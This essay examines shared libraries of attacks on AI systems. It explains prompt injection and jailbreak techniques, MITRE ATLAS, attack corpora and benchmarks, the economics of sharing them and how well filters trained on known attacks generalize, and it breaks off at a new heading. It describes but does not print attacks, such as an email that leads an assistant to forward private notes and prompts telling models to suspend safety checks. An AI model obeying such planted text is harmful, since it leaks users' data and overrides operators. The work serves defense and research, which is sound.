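# Open shared libraries of attacks on AI systems: collective defense or help for attackers

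## What a library of attacks on AI systems contains

An attack library is a maintained collection of attack behaviors against AI systems, shared with the public or within a group. An attack behavior is anything an attacker does, or gets an AI system to do, and a library can record it as a single sentence or as a working program. Companies, university researchers and at least one large nonprofit already run such libraries, and many are free for anyone to read. A bank testing its customer-service chatbot can look up how others have fooled similar chatbots, but so can someone who wants to fool the bank's chatbot. Whether a public library protects more people than it endangers depends in large part on how much detail it includes, because a plain description of an attack and a text that carries it out differ considerably in how useful they are to attackers and defenders.

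### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a chatbot, the continuation is an answer. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, email or a command line, so its output can send a message or delete a file. The operator, the company that builds a product on a model, usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user never sees.

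A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, and any web page or document it opens as a single stream of text. In *SoK*, a systematization of research on prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) trace the vulnerability to this design, in which any text in the stream can influence the model's next action. Developers publish an order of authority in which the operator outranks the user and a retrieved web page has no authority, but models do not always follow it.

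Suppose an office worker asks her AI email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, looks like a newsletter but contains an instruction for the assistant to send the notes from yesterday's meeting to an outside address. A human secretary would find the instruction odd and read on. If the attack works, the assistant sends the notes and then produces a good summary, and the worker may never notice.

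A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in material an AI system reads, which the system then follows against its user's or operator's wishes. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the instructions, for example in an email. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types them into the chat, perhaps to make a shop's support bot recommend a competitor.

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid, such as giving instructions for a weapon. It defeats the training that makes a model refuse, while an injection overrides somebody else's instructions. Many attacks do both, but some do only one. Making a translation tool write computer code is an injection that breaks no safety rule, and a role-playing trick on a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak with no instructions to override. Anyone who assembles a library has to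 deal with this distinction. Of the 24 attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis took from one agent-safety benchmark, 20 turned out to be jailbreaks.

OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly since late 2025 that developers can contain prompt injection but not fully solve it. A vendor can usually fix an ordinary software vulnerability with a patch, but a recorded injection may keep working in some reworded form.

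### Five levels of detail

A library could record the email attack at any of five levels. These levels follow Damianakis and Psounis, who distinguish between what an attacker requests, how the text presents the request, and how the attacker found the text.

The sparsest record gives only the target behavior, which is the harmful outcome an attack tries to produce in a test scenario, and omits how the attack works. For the imaginary entry, the target behavior would be the assistant sending private meeting notes to an address outside the company. A defender can still act on this, for example by asking whether the assistant needs to message outsiders at all, requiring the user's confirmation, or setting an alarm on outgoing attachments. These measures work regardless of how the attacker words the attack.

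A technique is a general way of attacking, described without a working example. At this level the entry adds that the planted text poses as a note from the user and presents the forwarding as a routine step to complete before the summary. A defender can now check whether the product gives the model any reliable way to tell the user's words from a stranger's, and can write a test of their own. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into 34 techniques under six classes, one for each thing an attacker can change while keeping the same request:

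- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how legible it is to a filter
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation in which the model is supposed to be acting
- the form the answer must take

The imaginary email uses two of these. It changes the instruction by slipping a step into the user's task, and it gives a reason to comply by claiming the user's authority. This is typical, since the median template in the labeled benchmarks combines two classes and three techniques.

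A template records the actual wording of an attack, with a blank where the request goes. It would include the false note from the user in full but leave out the sentence about meeting notes. A tester can fill the blank with a hundred different requests to create a hundred tests. Templates are also useful for training an input filter, a classifier that checks a request before the main model processes it, because the filter has to recognize the wording around the request whatever its topic.

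An attack string is the exact text that makes an attack work on a given system, which in this example is the complete email. Ideally, the library also records the name and version of the assistant it worked on. Defenders use strings to reproduce a failure, to confirm that a repair works, and to repeat the check after every update. For most attacks, a competent writer who knows the technique could write their own string with patience. But some strings are sequences of apparently meaningless characters that an optimization program found, and no one could write those from a description.

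The fullest record is an automated attack generator, a program that writes candidate emails, tries them on the assistant and revises them based on the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents PAIR, a method that uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another. Against the models of that time, finding a working jailbreak took 34 seconds and cost about three cents on average. With a generator, a defender can test a new safeguard against attacks that are in no library yet and use the successful ones as training material. Damianakis and Psounis have begun to work this way. In preliminary experiments, their generator refined known injections against current models and succeeded at least once on a high share of the test tasks.

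Delivery, or how the text reaches the model, matters at all five levels. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found that in many of them the wording was plain and the attack relied on how it was delivered, for instance in a comment hidden in a web page's code where no human reader would see it. A record that preserves the exact words but omits where they were hidden may be less useful than a one-line description of the hiding place.

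### Measuring whether an attack works

Libraries often attach numbers to their entries, most commonly the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same email can fail once and succeed on the next try. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define success as a probability. In simplified notation, for a planted text *x*,

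p(x) = Pr[ J(R, O) = true ],

where R is the model's response after it has read *x*, O is the attacker's objective, and J is a fixed judge that decides whether R achieves O. The attacker looks for the *x* that makes this probability as high as possible.

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still have a high success rate per task if the attacker can retry. If an attack works once in fifty tries (p = 0.02) and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Two libraries could therefore correctly publish different rates for the same attack on the same product, 2% per attempt and 87% per task of 100 attempts.

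An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge that decides whether each response counts as a jailbreak, so rates from two libraries with different judges are not strictly comparable. Human judges are slow, so researchers mostly use another language model, which also makes mistakes. Robey compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses, and reported how often each judge missed a real jailbreak or wrongly reported one.

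An attack transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. Robey measured transfer by collecting the prompts that had broken a source model and calculating what percentage also broke a second one. Transfer is a basic property of a library entry, because a string that works only on the model where someone found it soon stops being useful.

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defense it faces. Contestants in the LLMail-Inject competition produced many of these by attacking a simulated email assistant protected by several defenses and repeatedly revising their messages. Damianakis and Psounis compared a sample of 4,000 templates from the competition with 4,663 from thirteen benchmarks. Contestants disguised their text, for example by encoding or rewording it, in 69% of templates, compared with 5% in the benchmarks. They imitated a trusted format,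 such as a system message, in 76% of templates, compared with 35% in the benchmarks. The comparison covers only one competition and pools strong and weak defenses, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that collections written without a defense in mind contain too few of the methods attackers use when they face one.

### MITRE ATLAS

The most developed catalog of techniques is MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains with contributions from industry. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, it began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and took its current name in 2021. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks.

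ATLAS is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at a given stage, such as getting a first foothold or carrying data out. Each column lists the techniques that achieve that goal, some with narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also includes mitigations, which block or weaken techniques, and case studies, which break a documented attack into steps and assign a technique to each one. Fourteen of the sixteen tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers how much of a model the attacker can reach, from public queries to the full internal parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practice on.

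One case study in ATLAS shows how the parts fit together. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks its employer's systems to find faults, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model enough to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. A defender who reads the case can ask at each step whether anyone in their company would have noticed.

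In about eight months, the number of techniques in the catalog grew by about half and the number of case studies by nearly three quarters. In autumn 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The data file for the May 27, 2026 release (MITRE, 2026) contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques. For that release, CyberDefenders reports about 170 techniques and sub-techniques combined, and 57 case studies. EC-Council, a training body, gives 35 mitigations. MITRE has published more releases since May, including one in August 2026.

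Much of the new material concerns attacks on agents. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents. One is altering an agent's stored memory so that its behavior stays changed in later conversations. Another is searching an agent's configuration for passwords to other services. A third is using the agent's own tools to send data out, as in the imaginary email. Each has a description of a few sentences and no sample text. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the project phase ending with the April 2026 update added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. They also report a move to monthly releases.

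ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each technique. The grade "feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Readers need these grades because some of the case studies describe demonstrations by security firms rather than crimes. The case about Slack's AI assistant lists PromptArmor, a security firm that demonstrated the flaw, as the actor, and at least one case about the agent OpenClaw lists HiddenLayer, another security firm.

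MITRE's *ATLAS* mostly catalogs techniques, but tools are being developed around it. Its public repositories offer the data in formats that security software can load directly. Cunningham and Dotter also describe code that MITRE planned to release publicly, which emulates attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. Defenders can run such code, unlike a written description, but it also moves the project some way from techniques toward templates and strings.

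### Benchmarks, archives, findings and incidents

A research benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a rule for scoring them. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes HarmBench as a standardized framework for automated red teaming, which lets researchers compare how models respond to the same categories of attack. AgentDojo tests agents by giving them tasks to carry out with tools and planting injections in the data that the tools return. Damianakis and Psounis found that AgentDojo's 36 templates cover four of their six classes of attack, and that two other common agent benchmarks cover only two. None of the three contains a template that places the model in a fictional or altered situation. A good score on one of these benchmarks is evidence mainly about the classes of attack it covers.

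Archives of attack strings store the text of the attacks. JailbreakBench pairs 100 target behaviors, ten in each of ten categories, with a collection of jailbreak prompts, called artifacts, that various methods produced for them. PICorpus, which Damianakis and Psounis released in October 2026, is far larger. It merges twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions and, where possible, separates the template from the request. Its size is a poor guide to how many of its attacks work, because much of the corpus consists of competition entries, and only about 2% of distinct entries succeeded in the two competitions with recorded outcomes. Some entries are not attacks. The corpus does not include the largest known collection, the raw logs of the game Gandalf, which contain more than 40 million submissions and which the company Lakera keeps private.

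A lot of attack text also circulates without a real curator, so attackers already have material to read before a new library appears. Jaiswal and colleagues gathered attacks partly from Reddit threads and GitHub repositories because, they argue, formal benchmarks can miss the variety of what people try in practice. They published the resulting 94 injection and 73 jailbreak scenarios.

Databases of published findings are more like annotated bibliographies. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, runs the *Language Model Security Database*, which had 985 entries in September 2026, of which 267 matched a filter for agents. Not every entry describes an attack; some describe tests of how well agents find software flaws. A typical entry has a title, a short summary, the name of the underlying paper and the models its researchers tested. One entry summarizes evidence that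 information can survive in an agent's plans and summaries after someone deletes it from the agent's memory. A human reviewer approves each entry before it appears. The summaries are general, but the paper named in an entry may well contain the exact text of the attack.

Records of incidents and sightings document what has happened outside the laboratory. EchoLeak, a real counterpart to the imaginary email, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email extract company data without the recipient clicking on anything. It is in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Other records come from searching the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 planted injections, roughly one in 100,000, and a measurement by Google of a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026. Incident records can also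 provide material for the catalogs. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE studied a series of incidents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped the events to ATLAS techniques and looked for the few steps on which attackers most depended.

| Library | Content | Curator | Access | Updating |
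|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Tactics, techniques, mitigations, case studies | MITRE, with outside contributors | Public | Monthly |
| AgentDojo | Agent tasks with planted injections | Academic researchers | Public, open license | Research release, 2024 |
| JailbreakBench | Target behaviors and jailbreak prompts | Academic researchers | Public | Research release, 2024 |
| PICorpus | Templates and attack strings from 20 datasets | Damianakis and Psounis | Public, open license | Fixed version, 2026 |
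| Language Model Security Database | Summaries of published research | Promptfoo | Public | After human review, no fixed schedule |

These collections are hard to combine. None of the public injection datasets that Damianakis and Psounis surveyed uses a standard set of attack categories, and some label a text only as an attack or not. They also counted 1,488 categories across 44 earlier taxonomies and labeling schemes. Just over half describe how an attack text works, and the rest describe something else, such as the attacker's goal or the channel of delivery. A defender checking whether a new attack is already recorded may have to search for it under several names.

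## Public good, club good or commons

Building and updating attack libraries costs money, but most readers pay nothing. The kind of good a library is partly determines whether that arrangement can last and whether a curator should restrict access. Economists classify goods by whether people can be excluded from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others.

A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it at a reasonable cost. A public good, such as street lighting, is both. The non-rivalry test comes from Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods for which each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption" (quoted critically in Murray Rothbard's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*). *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization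 of the standard rationale for public goods*, by Desmarais-Tremblay, traces the two-part definition to Richard Musgrave in 1969, though Samuelson often gets the credit for both tests.

A sandwich is rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. Many goods have only one of these properties. A club good is excludable but non-rival, like a members' swimming pool on an uncrowded day. James Buchanan introduced the category in 1965 because he thought the pure cases were rare. In a passage that opens Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), he wrote that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness". A common-pool resource, often called a commons, is rival but hard to exclude people from. Nobody can easily keep boats out of an ocean fishery, for example, but each fish that one crew catches is gone for the others. Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage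 such resources.

Rivalry and excludability are easy to confuse. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (Dykstra and Yurcik, 2026) defines a non-excludable good as one where one party's use does not prevent another's, which is the definition of non-rivalry. The difference matters for an attack library, which is non-rival because any number of people can read the same text, but excludable because the curator can put it behind a login.

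### Four collections

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena shows that whether a library of attacks is a public good or a club good depends largely on what its organizers decide to share. The security company Gray Swan ran the Arena as a public competition with AI labs and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Anyone can download the test environment without the attack strings, plus 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen that did not work on any closed model. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Only the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received everything.

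| Collection | Does one reader's use leave less for others? | Who can read it? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public technique catalog, such as MITRE ATLAS | No | Anyone, including attackers | Public good |
| Feed for members of an ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center) | Hardly | Organizations in one sector | Club good |
| Paid threat feed | Hardly | Anyone who pays | Club good |
| Full Arena dataset | Not by reading, but training on it can spoil it as a test | Labs in part, two government institutes in full | Club good |

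The organizers of the LLMail-Inject competition had similar material but chose to release it, which made their dataset a public good. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a release of the platform, the code, the details of the defenses and all the collected data.

The feeds run by an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) and by a commercial vendor are both club goods, but they exclude different groups. An ISAC admits organizations whose identity and sector it can check. A vendor that checks only payment may be more likely to exclude a small clinic than a well-funded criminal group.

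Exclusion also gets harder as a club grows. In Buchanan's theory, a club has a best size because new members share the cost but eventually cause crowding. Readers of a threat feed do not crowd one another, but any of them could leak it. If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking the data in a given year, a club of 10 would have about a 10% chance of a leak and a club of 100 about a 63% chance. After a leak, the club can no longer keep the data from outsiders.

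### When some readers are attackers

The usual argument for leaving a public good open is that an extra user adds no cost. Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, on Econlib, gives the orthodox version, which is that excluding anyone from the good is inefficient once it has been produced. This does not follow for an attack library, because the extra user may be an attacker. Rothbard objected to calling protection a collective want because robbers do not want it, but an attack library has the opposite problem, since both attackers and defenders want it.

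A simple calculation shows what openness then depends on. Suppose a defender who reads an entry prevents a loss of *b*, an attacker who reads it causes an additional loss of *h*, and a share *q* of readers are attackers. The expected value of admitting one more reader is

(1 − q)b − qh,

which is positive only if q < b/(b + h). If an attacker does 99 times as much harm as a defender prevents, the entry should be open only if fewer than one reader in 100 is an attacker. Both *b* and *h* vary with the level of detail. A one-sentence target behavior tells an attacker almost nothing new, so *h* is close to zero and almost any mix of readers is acceptable. A working string against a product that nobody has repaired is a much harder case.

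Supporters of sharing accept this drawback. Schneider, Sedenberg and Mulligan (2016), in *Public Cybersecurity and Rationalizing Information Sharing*, compare cybersecurity with public health, but note that news about a disease is unlikely to spread it, whereas news about a vulnerability can help attackers. Even publishing a patch can help them, because they can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it.

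### Value that use wears out

Unlike an ideal public good, library entries can also lose value through use. When a developer blocks an attack string, attackers can no longer use it against that product, but it also becomes less useful for finding the product's weaknesses. The problem is worse for fixed tests. If a developer trains a model on the attacks in a benchmark, a good score no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. As with the fishery, the loss also falls on others, in this case the customers and regulators who relied on the score.

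There are signs that shared attacks become less useful as people use them, though this is hard to separate from ordinary aging. *LLMail-Inject* reports that models are reaching the maximum score on older injection benchmarks. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favors the newer model, since some of the attacks were included because they had beaten the older one. It also doesn't show that Google trained on these attacks, because Gemini 3 Pro may just be better at ignoring planted instructions.

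Attack techniques seem to stay effective longer than specific attack strings. Two of the three most successful strategies in the Arena were forms of social engineering that researchers had described long before: telling the model to suspend its safety checks, and promising rewards or threatening punishments. A catalog of techniques therefore stays close to a pure public good for longer than an archive of strings or a fixed benchmark.

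Curators can replace overused attacks or limit their use, much as fishery managers restock fish or restrict the catch. The Arena's organizers replace attacks by running new rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The organizers limit use by offering to test models on the full benchmark on request, so a developer can get a score without seeing the attacks.

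### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Public goods also differ in how individual contributions combine. Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in 1983, and the economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied them to computer security with the example of a city wall:

- **Total effort:** the strength of the wall depends on the sum of everyone's work.
- **Weakest link:** the wall is only as good as its lowest point.
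- **Best shot:** there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

In Varian's model, participant *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ* to maximize

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Here *vᵢ* is what a working system is worth to participant *i*, *cᵢ* is their cost per unit of effort, and *P(F)* is the probability that the system works. *F* is the sum of all efforts in the total-effort case, the smallest effort in the weakest-link case, and the largest effort in the best-shot case.

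Suppose, for example, that P(F) = 1 − e⁻ᶠ, so that each additional unit of effort helps less than the one before. A participant working alone then stops when reliability reaches 1 − cᵢ/vᵢ. Take three companies with the same cost per unit of effort, for which a working system is worth 20, 5 and 2 times that cost. Working alone, they would stop at 95%, 80% and 50%. Under total effort or best shot, the company that values the system most does all the work, and reliability is 95%. Under weakest link, reliability cannot exceed 50%, however much effort the other two companies make. If the three could agree on a common level of effort that maximized their joint benefit, reliability would be 89%.

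If a fourth company joins, for which a working system is worth only 1.25 times the unit cost, reliability stays at 95% under best shot but falls to 20% under weakest link. Varian proves that when participants differ in their costs, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more of them join. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) used laboratory experiments to confirm the related prediction that free-riding is lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot.

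### Finding an attack and stopping it everywhere

Finding an attack looks like a best-shot good, because once one person has found and recorded it, a second discovery adds little. Stopping the attack looks like a weakest-link good, because it keeps working wherever somebody has not dealt with it.

The most widely successful template in the Arena supports the first half of this argument, since one finder was enough. The template presents the exchange as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes of wording, it accounted for 63 successful submissions, all from one participant, and it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The next three groups of near-identical attacks also had one contributor each, while a fifth group came from nine people.

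However, an attack that beats an easy target helps mainly the owners of other easy targets, while one that beats the hardest target is useful to almost every defender. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from the vulnerable Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, which may exaggerate transfer, but the difference between the two directions is very large.

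One person can supply the most valuable entry in a library of attacks, but covering the many ways a model can fail depends more on the total effort of all contributors. In the Arena, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of running out.

The weakest-link half of the argument needs more qualification, because it applies across companies only when damage spreads. If a shop's assistant leaks only the shop's own records, other companies are no worse off, and protecting that assistant is largely a private good. But the Arena's scenarios included a coding agent that an attacker steers into adding a backdoor to the software it is repairing, which would expose everyone who later installs that software. The weakest-link argument also applies inside one company, where an attacker needs only one unprotected place from which an agent reads outside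 text.

A model developer can sometimes stop an attack for all its customers at once, which reduces the number of links. To stop the simulation template, the developers of nine models would need to act, rather than every company that uses those models. But Dziemian and colleagues doubt that training models to resist attacks will be enough. They call for systems that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it, and each product needs these limits.

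This lopsidedness also affects attackers' incentives. In a short section on adversaries, Varian models the outcome as depending on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each side's behavior depends on its cost of effort divided by the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to work at full capacity. Publishing an attack can lower both ratios. Suppose the ratio is 0.4 for the defender and 0.6 for the attacker, and publication cuts the defender's cost by a tenth and the attacker's by half. The ratios become 0.36 and 0.30, which gives the attacker the advantage. Publishing a ready-made attack string could plausibly have this effect, because an attacker can use it immediately while defenders still have many products to repair. Publishing a general description of a technique is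 less likely to do so.

### The argument for calling a library a public good

The case for treating an attack library as a public good, and paying for it as one, has four premises:

1. Cybersecurity is a public good.
2. Sharing knowledge of attacks produces cybersecurity.
3. A library of that knowledge is itself non-rival and non-excludable.
4. Private parties supply too little of such a good, so governments or groups of users must step in.

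In *Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (2011), Mulligan and Schneider argued that prevention, risk management and deterrence had all failed as doctrines, and proposed a new one modeled on public health. In a 2016 restatement with Sedenberg, they argued that cybersecurity meets both tests for a public good, because one user's benefit from a secure network does not reduce another's, and it is hard to exclude users of a secure system from the benefit. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo replied in 2019 that this treats different activities as one. Taddeo argued that robustness is a club good, because building robust systems costs money and buyers who cannot pay go without, but that society should treat it as a public good. Taddeo would not extend that treatment to monitoring for threats, which endangers privacy, or to striking back at attackers, which risks escalation. By this reasoning, a shared attack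 library has a stronger claim to public support when developers use it to harden their models than when companies use it to justify scanning everyone's messages.

Others object that attackers, unlike germs, plan. Schneider and colleagues answer that preventive measures such as vaccines and software patches work whatever the attacker's motive. That answer is persuasive for flaws that a patch removes, but less so for prompt injection, where an attacker can reword a blocked attack and try again.

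Dykstra and Yurcik point out that attackers learn what works by trying their methods on many targets, while defenders typically see only the attacks on their own systems. Pooling what defenders see would narrow this gap. But even if security is a public good, the things used to produce it need not be, just as the bricks in a city wall are private goods even though the wall protects everyone inside. Schneider and colleagues recommend opening as much data as possible and putting the rest behind limited access and special agreements.

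A public catalog of attack techniques is a public good. A members' feed is not, because it excludes outsiders, and a benchmark becomes less of a public good each time a developer trains on it.

**Private undersupply.** Dykstra and Yurcik give the example of a bank that pays the full cost of a strong defense while others in its sector share the benefit. The bank will invest less than would be best for society. Dourado's *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012) calls it a "colossal error" to infer a market failure from such a spillover alone, because people often find private arrangements that deal with it. Economists long used the lighthouse as the standard example of a public good, until Ronald Coase found that private builders had put up most of Britain's seventeenth-century lighthouses. A harbor that could charge docking fees had a reason to build one.

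AI labs are somewhat like the harbor because they sell access to models and gain when those models resist attack. Together with the UK institute, they sponsored the Arena, which offered $40,000 in prizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says Reflection and other labs are also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for prompt injections. Dourado's objection therefore has some force, because at least part of this work attracts private money. But ships could see a lighthouse without paying its owner, while a hospital that wants to test its own AI agent has no access to most of the successful attacks the sponsors helped pay for. The hospital can download the Arena's environment and 95 attacks on Qwen.

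## What defenders gain from known attacks

A hospital that obtains a set of known attacks can build a filter that blocks similar ones, and it can run the attacks against its own AI agent to find out which still work. Both uses are worthwhile, but published figures tend to overstate the benefit because they usually come from tests on attacks that resemble the ones the defender already had.

### One example per strategy

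*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result on blocking. At the time, new defenses against jailbreaks were failing soon after release, and attackers had publicly broken one of the strongest within hours. Peng and colleagues proposed that developers put less effort into a defense that resists everything, and instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears. They wanted to know how many examples of a jailbreak a defender would need to block others of its kind.

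They took six published jailbreak strategies. One of them encodes the forbidden request, for instance, and another leads up to it over several turns of conversation. Each strategy had an ordinary version and an altered one, such as a different code, to imitate attackers who adjust a method after a developer blocks it. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind the same input filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2. The defense then worked in three steps:

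1. The defender observes one or a few successful jailbreaks from each strategy.
2. A language model summarizes how each example works and writes about 1,000 variants per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The defender uses these variants, together with ordinary harmless requests, to update the defense.

Peng and colleagues compared five methods for the third step. The first fine-tuned the input filter, or trained it further, on the new examples. The second trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the text. The third gave the filter the five most similar known attacks alongside each new request. The fourth had a language model write text-matching rules, and the fifth added a protective passage to every user's prompt.

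Fine-tuning the filter worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same kind of attack and more than 15-fold on the altered variants. The text-matching rules also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same kind of attack, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered variants, as expected of rules that look for particular wording.

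Training on machine-made variants made the filter much more effective. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned it only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. An attack library therefore doesn't need thousands of near-identical strings to help train such a filter, since a defender can generate them from one. But the method starts from a working text, so a defender who has only a description of the technique must first write an example and check that it works.

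Fine-tuning hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, perhaps partly because the harmless requests used for training and for measuring refusals came from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

### Somebody has to notice the attack

In the experiment, the defender starts with examples of successful jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognize a success by analyzing the model's output afterwards, even if no check was fast enough to stop it at the time. In practice, an attacker with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and a company that sees only its own traffic may never come across it. Sharing helps most in such cases, because when one company notices an attack, all the others can use it as their first example.

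The approach also requires that developers update their systems quickly and that no single successful attack does much damage. The second condition is reasonable for a jailbreak that produces insults, but much less so for one that supplies a missing step in making a weapon, or for an injection that makes a hospital's agent send out a patient's file. All six strategies were jailbreaks, so the result may not carry over to prompt injection.

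The experiment also didn't include anyone attacking the updated filter, since the altered variants were part of the benchmark from the start. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a response system works might design attacks around it.

### Filters and unfamiliar attacks

The altered attacks were closely related to those in the training data. In studies from 2026, filters did considerably worse on attacks from other sources.

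Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained filters on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text, about 105,000 samples in total. The filters use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Fomin scored them by AUC, the probability that a filter ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filters scored at least 0.996 when the test samples came from the same datasets as the training samples. When Fomin instead trained them on 17 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, scores fell by 0.08 to 0.165, depending on the language model.

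The gap probably arises partly because eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text. A filter can do well on such data by recognizing where a text came from, and a classifier that Fomin trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time. Disabling the shortcuts identified in the study barely changed the score, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts explain it. Still, a curator who wants entries to be useful for training should probably include harmless texts in the same formats as the attacks.

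Fomin also tested several ready-made filters that a small company might download. Meta's PromptGuard 2 detected 37% of indirect injections and flagged 0.4% of harmless texts. Protect AI's detector caught 8% and flagged 4.2%. Deepset's detected nearly every attack in the collection but also flagged 82% of the harmless texts, which makes it useless in practice.

A detector's results depend heavily on the type of attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set Protect AI's detector and two sizes of PromptGuard 2 to each flag about 1% of harmless prompts from one dataset. At those fixed settings, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type. On average, they gave the attacks they missed a probability of 1% or less of being attacks, so a defender could not fix the problem by sending borderline cases to a human reviewer. Biswas traced the failures to the detectors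 responding to harmful-sounding content rather than to the presence of an instruction where none belongs.

It would be natural to answer that a library should simply collect more attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that this can backfire. One detector they studied compares each request with a reference set of 1,600 harmful and harmless prompts. They replaced 200 of the harmful ones with examples from a single family of attacks that the detector had been missing:

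| Protected model | Detection of the added family, before and after | Average detection of eleven other families, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% |
| Llama 2 | 4% → 71% | 61% → 56% |
| Mistral | 44% → 32% | 47% → 10% |

On Mistral, the change made everything worse, including detection of the attack family it was meant to help with. In a control test, Tehabsim and colleagues swapped in ordinary harmful prompts, and detection of the added family did not improve on any of the four models. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and a larger filter trained in the usual way may be less sensitive to such changes. Still, a new library entry won't necessarily help everyone who trains on it.

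Public collections also leave out whole kinds of attack. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, found no dataset of Italian conversations labeled by jailbreak technique that covered attacks spread over several messages, so they had 48 students attack an Italian model and published the resulting 1,364 conversations. Each message in such an attack can look harmless by itself, which leaves little for a filter trained on single prompts to detect. Jaiswal and colleagues tested five lightweight defenses on small open models and found that they stopped simple attacks, but long prompts full of reasoning consistently got past them.

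These findings are compatible with Peng's. A filter trained on known attacks seems to block those attacks and their close variants well, and its performance on anything else is hard to predict.

### What AI companies deploy

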